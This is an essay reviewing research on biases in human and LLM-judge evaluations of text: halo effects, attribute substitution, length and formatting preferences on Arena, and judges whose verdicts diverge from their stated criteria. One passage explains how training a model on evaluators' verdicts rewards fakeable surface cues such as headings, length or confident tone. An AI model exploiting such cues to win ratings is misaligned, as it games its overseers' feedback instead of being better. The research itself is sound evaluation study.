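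Hsee argued that prominence could not explain his own results. Telling students the range of distortion figures didn't change how likely they were to regard sound quality as the most important thing about a CD player, yet it removed the reversal. This is fairly strong evidence against prominence as the explanation for differences between judging one option and judging two. It doesn't rule out a prominence effect when people pick winners, because Hsee's students gave prices. Hsee mainly varied what people could see, whereas Tversky and his colleagues showed both programs to both groups and varied the question they had to answer. A pairwise vote on two texts changes both at once, so its outcome is hard to predict from either line of research alone.

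### Answering an easier question

Both explanations assume that evaluators are trying to answer the question they were asked. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, propose that people often answer an easier question without noticing, which they call attribute substitution. It happens when the attribute being judged is hard to assess, a related one comes to mind readily, and slower, more deliberate thinking doesn't correct the answer. For example, an evaluator asked which answer is better might instead judge which one looks more thorough.

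The standard example is a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants read a short personality sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., written to fit the stereotype of a computer scientist. One group ranked nine fields of study by how likely Tom was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student there, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The sizes of the fields should have strongly affected the likelihood rankings, but those rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated sizes.

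The same design would work for texts. One group would judge which answers are best, and another would judge only which are best laid out. A correlation near 1 between their judgments would suggest substitution, unless the well laid-out answers really were better, so the test needs answers whose layout doesn't match their quality. Similarly, the sketch in the Tom W. experiment fitted the fields with few students.

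A person can substitute the question of whether an answer has headings for the question of whether it is good without noticing. Unlike someone who knowingly rejects every answer without headings, this person thinks they are judging overall quality, so reminding them that correctness matters more may not change their verdict.

The halo effect can mislead an evaluator in a similar way, by changing how well the output seems to meet the other criteria. Saal (1980) traces references to it back to 1909, but the landmark study was Edward Thorndike's in 1920. Thorndike examined officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities and thought the ratings agreed too closely to be independent. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the figures for one judge, whose ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated 0.58 with his ratings for leadership, 0.64 with those for character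 and 0.51 with those for physique.

Those correlations are suspicious, particularly the one with physique, but they don't prove a halo. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out that pleasant people may be better looking on average. They therefore manipulated the overall impression by showing 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half cold and distrustful. On an 8-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

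Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, compared with very few of the cold group. He might of course have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the recordings without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. (A silent recording can't rule out a change in his accent, so that part of the result is less secure.)

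Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to judging texts. Male students marked an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, especially if the essay was poor. A photograph takes a second to judge and has no bearing on the essay's quality. It influenced the students even though they had the whole essay to read, which suggests that a halo does not only fill in missing information.

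The students in the Michigan experiment were largely unaware that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Most of those asked said it hadn't. Those who saw the cold version tended to reverse cause and effect, saying that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Evaluators may therefore sincerely give the wrong reasons for their verdicts. A rater could report that an answer lost because it was inaccurate, when the rater only thought it inaccurate because it looked untidy.

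### When one reason is enough

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) argue in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* that relying on a single criterion can be a very good way to decide. Their lexicographic rule, take-the-best, answers questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person has heard of only one of the cities, the rule picks that one. Otherwise, it checks yes/no cues, starting with the one that is most often right, and stops at the first cue that favours one city.

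Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They measured each cue's validity, which is how often the city with the cue is the larger of a pair when the other city lacks it. Being the national capital had a validity of 1.00 but distinguished only 2% of pairs. Having a team in the top football league had a validity of 0.87 and distinguished 30%. They then simulated people who knew different numbers of cities and cues, and ran about 858 million comparisons.

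Across all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression, a statistical method that uses every cue and calculates the best weights, was right 65.7% of the time, and counting the favourable cues was right 65.6% of the time. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 pieces of information available for each pair.

This shows that ignoring information doesn't always reduce accuracy, but not that one reason is better than several. The methods scored nearly the same on the city data. Two weighted rules did score lower, at about 62%, but only because they sometimes picked a city the simulated person had never heard of. Once Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them choose the recognised city, the gap disappeared. Even a version of take-the-best that tried the cues in random order got 64.7%, since no cue in the set was worse than chance.

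Take-the-best matches a weighted rule exactly if the weights rank the cues in the same order and fall as steeply as the 4, 2 and 1 in the earlier example. It comes close if the later cues mostly repeat the information in the first, or if the evaluator doesn't know enough about them to use them well, as may be true of a marker with one minute per text. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a rule for classifying heart attack patients that used three yes/no questions and was more accurate than statistical methods with up to 19 variables.

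But all of this depends on the cues staying valid. A German city doesn't acquire a football team to look larger, whereas a writer who learns that readers prefer headings can add them in a minute. Suppose that 80% of good answers have headings and only 20% of bad ones do. In a pair with one good and one bad answer, there is a 64% chance that only the good one has headings (0.8 × 0.8) and a 4% chance that only the bad one does (0.2 × 0.2). When only one answer has headings, it is the better one in 64 out of 68 cases, a validity of 94%.

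Now suppose the writers of bad answers start adding headings, until 80% of their answers have them too. The cue's validity falls to 50%. If they reach 95% while the writers of good answers carry on as before, the good answer alone has headings in 4% of pairs and the bad one alone in 19%, so when only one answer has headings, the cue is right only about 17% of the time. An evaluator who still starts with headings will do far worse than chance on those pairs. Adding up the cues would also become less accurate, but a correct dose could still outweigh the headings, whereas an evaluator using take-the-best would decide on the headings and never check the dose.

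If every answer has headings, evaluators can't use headings to choose between them, so they move on to the next cue. That solves the problem if the next cue is correctness, but if it is length or a confident tone, writers can fake that instead. Nobody has to intend this, because training a language model on evaluators' verdicts rewards whatever features the winning answers had. To notice, evaluators would have to keep rechecking how well each cue predicts quality, which requires some other way of knowing which answers were better.

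### What essay markers reward

Researchers noticed early on that teachers reward different things when they mark essays. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) compared the marks that 20 readers gave 38 essays. They found considerable agreement among the readers, and three weak groups of like-minded readers, though they admitted these groups might be due to chance.

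In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers did not control the grading, because they wanted to see the differences of opinion. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

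Factor analysis grouped readers whose grades rose and fell together into five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the qualities from the study as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. A reader who focuses on mechanics might mark down a thoughtful paper for its spelling, which is easy to check, while one who focuses on ideas might hardly notice the errors. Profession explained little of the difference between readers, since those in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

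However, the schools account for only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from individual readers' preferences, and Diederich and colleagues also found substantial agreement about general merit. Critics, once including Haswell, have objected that the study reduces so many reactions to five factors. Haswell now partly defends Diederich because the scoring scale later developed from this work was meant to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences.

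A more serious limitation for the question of vetoes is that the analysis uses overall grades. If a reader gives a badly spelled paper a low grade, spelling may have had a veto or a heavy weight, or it may have made the ideas seem worse. Marks on separate criteria are a little more informative. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed such marks from a test of German as a foreign language. The raters differed strongly in severity and were much less consistent across criteria than across examinees, so a generally strict rater could be lenient about one criterion.

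In a follow-up, *Rater types in writing performance assessments* (2008), Eckes asked 64 of the test's raters how important they considered nine criteria, including fluency, completeness and grammatical correctness, on a four-point scale. The raters fell into six types that gave the criteria different importance. Experience and a shared set of criteria had not been enough to make them agree on priorities. But these were self-reports, and the Michigan experiment gives good reason to doubt that people know what drives their ratings. A rater who puts completeness first on a questionnaire might still give a higher mark to a less complete essay with fewer grammatical errors.

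## Length, language and style in human ratings of AI text

Researchers who study chatbots have an advantage over those who study essay marking, because they can have texts written with exactly the flaws they want and count how many votes a text loses for each flaw. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance* and found that crowd workers rated answers with serious factual errors above correct answers that were short or ungrammatical.

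### Wrong, short or ungrammatical

Wu and Aji took 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how best to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question, six kinds of answer at both about 100 words and about 50, and the researchers edited any that lacked the flaws they wanted. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were hard to miss. For example, one answer on stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

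The twelve versions form 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gave 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 377 workers judged an average of 14 comparisons each, so each comparison received about one vote. Workers had to wait 20 seconds before voting and could declare a tie. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects. Two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also judged the answers.

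The table gives the Elo ratings, with the 100-word version first and the 50-word version second. Every version started at 1000. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, Wu and Aji averaged them over 10,000 random orders.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 |
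| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 |

The crowd gave long answers with several major errors a score of 1025, short correct ones 970, and long correct ones with bad grammar 1015. The experts scored them 892, 1029 and 1108, putting the answers with major errors last. The preference for those answers therefore applies to people who vote quickly for small payments and doesn't carry over to more careful readers. Even among the crowd, their 10-point lead over the answers with bad grammar is practically a tie.

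The crowd as a whole gave length fairly little weight. All six long versions have higher ratings than all six short ones, whatever was wrong with them, which is the ranking we would expect if workers put length first, as the layout-first evaluator does with layout. But if every worker had done that, the longer answer would have won every time, and the ratings imply much smaller margins. Counting a tie as half a win, the best long answer should score about 73% against the worst short one, and the worst long answer only 52% against the best short one.

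The ratings pool everyone's votes, and individual workers may have voted differently from one another. The long answer with major errors should score about 58% against the short correct one. That would happen if all the workers leaned slightly towards length, or if one in six always chose the longer answer and the rest voted at random.

Length affected the experts' ratings too. Halving a correct answer lowered its rating by 133 points with the experts and 121 with the crowd. But the experts penalized factual errors far more heavily. Several major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 270 points with the experts and only 66 with the crowd. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small gaps between their ratings are unreliable, but the 216-point gap between bad grammar and major errors is probably not due to chance. Agreement between the two groups was very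 low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on the accuracy, helpfulness and language of each pair of answers. In its overall verdicts, GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and long answers with major errors above ungrammatical but factually correct ones. Its explanations of those verdicts had sometimes mentioned factual errors in the answer it preferred. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it reversed both rankings. Short correct answers scored 1158, against 993 for long answers with minor errors, and ungrammatical answers scored 1018, against 794 for long answers with major errors.

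Asking about accuracy separately didn't improve the crowd's ratings. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. Separate questions can help an evaluator who notices errors but lets other merits outweigh them, though they are not much use to one who hasn't checked the facts.

Style can also distort people's judgments of factual accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. They then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check, and marked a sample themselves. Excluding refusals, the researchers found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers, while the crowd workers found them in 2.2%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. Apparently, a confident tone created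 a halo effect that led the crowd workers to miss errors they had been asked to find.

Hosking and his colleagues also had a different group of workers score answers for overall quality, and used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The regression treated the penalties as additive, so it could estimate the weight of each error but couldn't have detected a veto.

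### Charging for style on a leaderboard

Nobody plants the flaws on Arena, where visitors vote on whatever two models happen to write, so any separation of style from content has to be statistical. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a method called style control. (LMSYS was the research group that ran the site at the time.) To the difference between two models' strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula, style control adds the differences in style between the two answers that the visitor saw:

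$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $z_1$ compares the lengths of the answers in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. The other three compare the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each comparison starts as the difference divided by the sum, which for length is $(L_A - L_B)/(L_A + L_B)$. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then normalised the values to make the coefficients comparable. The fit estimates the strengths $\theta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together from all the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by $\theta$ alone.

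Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. In the ordinary fit, A leads by about 70 points on the Elo-like scale. If A's answers are always longer by one unit of $z_1$ and the length coefficient is 0.25, length accounts for 43 of those points in the new fit, and A's lead falls to 27.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer than an equally strong model's wins about 56% of the time. The formatting coefficients were higher when LMSYS left length out of the fit. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

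After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

These coefficients can only be weights, because the formula adds style to strength, so a strong enough model can always make up for poor style. If a few visitors rejected every answer without headings, the fit would average their votes with everyone else's and produce a modest coefficient. An analyst could look for a veto in the same data by taking the pairs with the largest differences in style and checking whether the models' strengths still affected the result. If most visitors shared a veto, the models' strengths would not affect the result in those pairs.

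In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (a later name for the same site), extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted the answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative one and close to zero for emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

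In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, so even an unfriendly answer won fairly often. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Correctness may be part of the reason. LMArena's "very negative" sample is a blunt but correct denial that anyone ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while its "negative" sample gives a wrong solution to a riddle about sisters. Two samples prove little, but if such cases are common, some of the apparent effect of tone is due to correctness.

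Length had a large raw effect on a rival leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that sells data for training AI. Its users compare answers during their ordinary chats. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won only 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (well over a thousand English words) shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Most of the remaining comparisons would be ties, since users could also call both answers good or both bad. Because the shorter answer still won a fifth of the time, Scale AI's users can't all have automatically rejected the shorter answer.

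Scale AI's version of style control adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. With all three controlled for, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for formatting alone lifted OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a slow model's answer may be the result of more careful reasoning, in which case the correction removes points the model earned.

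Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena set the leaderboard for search-based answers to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, without style control, because style had different effects there than in chat. How much weight people give to style evidently depends on what they are using the answer for. In May 2026, after it began inserting comparisons into ongoing chats, Arena added two more terms of the same type as its style controls. One corrects for the advantage of appearing on the left, and the other for the advantage of coming from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the ranking code and some of the votes are public, so outsiders can check such choices.

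### Whether longer answers deserve to win

Correcting for the left-hand side is easy to defend, since being on the left doesn't make an answer better. Correcting for length is harder to defend, because the extra text can be useful. For example, a methotrexate answer that includes what to do after an overdose is longer and better than one that leaves it out. If long answers win because they contain more of what readers need, the preference for them isn't a bias, and style control penalises models for being thorough. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

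A regression can partly separate the effect of length on votes from the strength of the models. It estimates each model's strength, so the length coefficient isn't simply a result of better models writing more. The coefficient depends largely on how votes change when a model writes more or less than usual compared with its rivals. A regression can also show which rankings depend on the correction for length, which helps anyone choosing between two models.

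But a model may write more than usual when it has more to say. If one group of voters counted useful facts, another counted words, and every useful fact took twenty words, the two groups would cast identical votes and the regression would give them identical coefficients. More votes wouldn't help. Separating the two effects requires an experiment in which researchers lengthen answers without adding facts, or add facts without lengthening the answers, and then show the versions to voters at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this type.

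Wu and Aji did set the length of their answers deliberately, but their short answers also contained less, so their separate ratings for helpfulness and accuracy are more useful here. Experts rated long correct answers 1208 for helpfulness and short correct ones 979, which is reasonable if the long ones contained more advice. But they also rated the long ones higher for accuracy, 1180 to 1040, although neither contained factual errors. The crowd's accuracy ratings had a similar gap, 1056 to 963. Extra content doesn't make correct facts more accurate, so I take these gaps as a tentative sign of a halo effect from length, though Wu and Aji defined accuracy to include logical consistency, and the longer answers may have seemed better argued.

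Another reason for doubt is that people often don't read the extra words. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 crowd workers choose between pairs of answers on a screen that blurred the text except around the mouse pointer. The workers skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Someone who hasn't read the last paragraph can't have rewarded its content, though they may have noticed that it was there.

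The same behaviour could produce a veto, because a reader who dislikes the opening and stops there never learns how good the rest is. However, the tracking data don't show whether people stopped because they had already decided, or whether what put them off would have outweighed a better ending. Skipping also had no clear relation to how well workers agreed with one another. The answers averaged under 150 words, so the result may not hold for much longer ones.

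Hosking and colleagues, however, found that people's quality scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive. This is consistent with readers wanting more content but disliking padding.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection more directly. It analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between AI answers to scientific questions. The regression included each answer's length and its unique content, roughly the share of its meaning that the other answer lacked. One standard deviation more unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points, while the same increase in length changed it by −1.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These researchers seem to have rewarded what an answer added rather than its length.

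Hou and colleagues got the opposite result from a smaller dataset, ResearchQA, in which annotators with PhD-level training had judged 169 pairs. In that dataset, length added 21.4 points and unique content made no detectable difference. But all 169 pairs came from the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers and was also better in other ways, its whole advantage would appear as an effect of length. The SciArena result is much harder to dismiss because it covers 23 models and about seventy times as many comparisons.

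Both sets of estimates describe how much weight raters gave to each feature. The objection therefore holds for only some raters. The researchers who rated answers in SciArena showed little sign of preferring length for its own sake, while Wu and Aji's raters treated longer answers as more accurate when they were not.

### What researchers reward in citations

Hou and colleagues mainly studied citations. As with length, a reader can see the number of citations at a glance, but checking whether they support the text takes time. In SciArena, where researchers judged the answers, one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, whereas evaluators who went by appearances would presumably have favoured answers with more citations.

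They preferred answers that cited a variety of sources. Hou and colleagues measured variety with the formula $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations of four different papers score 2, and four citations of the same paper score 0. One standard deviation more variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points. The ResearchQA annotators had the same preferences but more strongly, with effects of −6.5 points for the number of citations and +11.7 points for variety.

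ResearchQA answers use numbered citations with a list of references at the end, and sometimes a number has no entry in the list or an entry has no number in the text. These mismatches are easy to check and may be a sign that the model invented a source. An answer lost 10.1 points for each additional standard deviation of mismatches. This penalty is substantial and fairly sensible, but far too small to override the answer's other qualities by itself.

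Hou and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference lists without changing the text of the answers. They showed these versions only to four language-model judges, so the results don't show how researchers would have reacted. In three separate tests, they changed the publication years to future ones, changed them to wrong past ones, or shuffled the words in the titles. Each change made every judge 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the damaged answer. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the judges.

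Hou and colleagues looked at answers that a judge had originally preferred in both orders of presentation. When the titles in the reference list were shuffled, 36% to 46% of these answers lost at least one of the two verdicts, depending on the judge. With wrong past years, 37% to 67% did. Many answers kept both verdicts, so a bad reference list did not automatically rule an answer out. It may have decided particular cases, but only a flip test could show that.

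All four judges reacted more strongly to the wrong past years than to the future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. A future publication date is impossible, and a reader can spot it without looking anything up. If the judges had simply penalized whatever was easiest to check, they should have penalized the future dates more.

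## Stated criteria and actual verdicts in language-model judges

An LLM judge can score several criteria for each of thousands of answers for a few tens of dollars, work that would take people a long time. Researchers can compare the judge's overall verdicts with its scores on the criteria in its prompt. If the verdicts don't follow from those scores, the judge is using some rule other than the stated one.

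### A style score that matches the verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared stated criteria with actual verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They instructed the judge to rule on five criteria before giving its verdict: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They let the judge decide how to weight the criteria, but told it not to mix them or favour longer answers. They defined style as varied vocabulary, some creativity and a friendly tone, without unnecessary lists, so a judge that rewarded bullet points for their own sake would have been ignoring its instructions.

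The four judges, from 2023 and 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average correlation between each criterion's score and the overall score.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

In another experiment, the researchers altered all the answers of the top-scoring model in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, compression by 63%, one wrong fact per answer by 13%, and bland, repetitive wording by 8%. At those rates, a model that had won half of its comparisons would win about 2% of them with the sarcastic tone and over 43% with the factual errors.

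The correlations can't show that style overrides truth, because they compare models and not individual answers. Suppose the same differences between models account for 10% of the variation in style scores and 10% of the variation in verdicts on single answers, and the remaining 90% of each is unrelated to the other. On single answers, style and verdict would correlate at only 0.1. Averaging over 500 questions would shrink the unrelated part from 0.9 to 0.0018, so the correlation between the models' averages would be 0.1/0.1018, or 0.98. The averages can therefore correlate almost perfectly even if the judge often goes against its own style score on single answers.

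Style doesn't stand out in the averages either, because completeness correlates almost as highly. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, and a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph will do badly on style, completeness and correctness alike.

Feuer and colleagues have some evidence that language-model judges reward something other than correctness. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Style may not explain the whole gap, because chat and exam questions also call for different abilities.

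The altered answers are more informative than the correlations, because the researchers made the changes themselves. But the changes differed greatly in size. In the published example, the original answer is a long plan for building a chatbot. The "wrong" version changes one line, which now recommends formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version changes nearly every line and loses some of the content. For example, a step that suggested four software libraries becomes a joke about having too many options. For the compressed version, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to strip out "helpful tips and commentary", so those answers probably deserved a lower score for completeness.

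The penalty for sarcasm also came partly from the prompt, which asked for a friendly tone. The judge determined only the size of the penalty. A loss of 96% is close to what a veto on sarcasm would produce, but the sarcastic answers were compared with only one baseline and did not otherwise vary in quality. To test for a veto, the researchers would have had to compare correct sarcastic answers with progressively worse friendly ones.

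A less well-known result from the same study is harder to explain by lost content. Adding genuine references to another model's answers removed nothing from them, but it lowered that model's score by 48% or 49%, depending on how the researchers chose and placed the references. GPT-4o-mini often called the references unnecessary, and some were only loosely relevant.

### Why this looks more like a halo

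A pure style veto would leave the judge's scores on the other criteria independent of style, whereas a halo would make them overlap.

Feuer and colleagues looked for such overlap in 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden factors that could account for many scores. The largest factor correlated about equally with completeness (0.84), correctness (0.81) and style (0.81), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was almost unrelated to conciseness and safety. Together with two smaller factors, these figures imply that correctness and style correlated at about 0.81 on single judgments, so averaging over questions can't explain the correlation.

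In a follow-up, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how well a judge's scores on the five criteria predict its verdict on the same pair, which they call schematic adherence. If $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$ in judgment $i$, and $o_i$ is the overall verdict on a five-point scale, they fit

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

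and calculate the share of the variance in verdicts that the fit explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. A second fit includes squares and products of the criterion scores, and the higher of the two $R^2$ values is taken as the share of the variance in verdicts that the scores explain.

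| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

They put the average at about 55%. Some of this is not the judges' fault. The new prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should matter for each question, so a judge that weighted correctness heavily for medicine and style heavily for poetry would have been following instructions. A fit with the same weights for every question would leave much of that variation unexplained. The scoring program also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't find a score in the judge's output. This happened in 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments in the two main settings, but in less than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's.

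Even so, a judge with a simple style veto would be far more predictable than most of those in the table. Suppose a judge rates one answer as worse than, equal to or better than the other on style and on correctness, and always follows style unless it is tied. If all nine combinations are equally common, a weighted sum with three times as much weight on style as on correctness explains 83% of the variance in verdicts. A veto by something outside the five criteria, such as length, could still account for some of the unexplained variance.

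Adding the squares and products explained only another 2% to 4% of the variance. This small gain doesn't establish a plain weighted rule, because these terms are badly suited to detecting a veto in comparisons. Swapping the two answers reverses the verdict and the sign of every difference in score, but leaves the squares and products of those differences unchanged. In the style-first example, the extra terms explain no additional variance, even though style decides the verdict whenever the answers differ on it.

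The 2025 study also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the judges couldn't properly tell the criteria apart. A halo effect is a plausible cause, but this comparison again included models from OPT-125m to GPT-4, so much of the correlation may come from stronger models doing better on every criterion.

Converting the verdicts to Elo-style ratings raised the explained variance to 99.8%. The researchers say this conversion hid the judges' uncertainty. As explained above, averaging hundreds of verdicts per model would probably have hidden much of it anyway.

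The halo effect in LLM judges is probably only partial. Wu and Aji's GPT-4 judge detected errors when they asked it about accuracy alone. In the 2025 study, scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but left the ranking of models much the same.

In *Judge Circuits*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 produce judgments and found that quite different judging tasks rely on the same small set of internal connections. If a model also uses one mechanism for different criteria, a halo effect would be unsurprising, but the study compared tasks and output formats, not criteria.

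### Scores that add up without causing the verdict

In *What makes the whole?* (ICML 2026), Bhat and Varma seem to have found the opposite. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The combined scores for separate traits reproduced the overall score well ($R^2$ between 0.755 and 0.934), so by that measure the judges followed their rubrics closely.

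But the judges' order of importance hardly matched the human one. Bhat and Varma measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation, and got values from −0.07 to 0.20. With five traits, 0.20 would mean that the judge and the humans agreed about which trait mattered more in six of the ten pairs. Bhat and Varma also damaged one trait at a time, and the overall score did not reliably change as it would have if the judge had built its verdict from the traits.

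A halo effect could produce both results. Suppose a judge forms a general impression of an essay, gives each of four traits about the same mark, with small random differences, and gives an overall score that matches the impression. A regression of overall scores on trait scores across many such essays would give each trait a weight of about 0.25 and predict the overall scores very well. Now suppose someone scrambles the paragraphs of an essay that scored 8 on every trait and overall. The judge lowers its organisation score to 4, but its general impression doesn't change. The regression predicts that the overall score will fall by one point, but the overall score stays at 8.

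When trait scores are nearly identical, many different sets of weights fit almost equally well. The regression's order of importance is then partly due to chance, so a low tau doesn't necessarily mean the judges had firm priorities that people would reject. The damage experiment avoids this problem because it changes the text and measures the judges' response directly.

A high $R^2$ can't rule out a veto either. The imaginary judge that always put style first had an $R^2$ of 0.83, in the middle of Bhat and Varma's range.

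The 2025 study may have found so much more unexplained variance because the tasks and rubrics differed. Bhat and Varma found that the structure of the rubric accounted for 38.4% of the variation in how the parts related to the whole, against 2.2% for the choice of model. A rubric for essays may therefore lead to different behaviour from one for open-ended chat, with instructions to adjust the weights to each question. This doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B differed enormously under the same rubric, although DeepSeek's missing scores probably account for part of that difference.

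### The same idea in different styles

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested more directly for a halo effect. They took research ideas from 600 papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding grand visions or overconfident claims. Others removed the substance, added a logical flaw or supplied more useful detail. A few combined a worse idea with more impressive language.

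Two people checked a sample of the versions meant to change only the style. They judged that over 92% kept the scientific substance and about 90% were still of the same quality.

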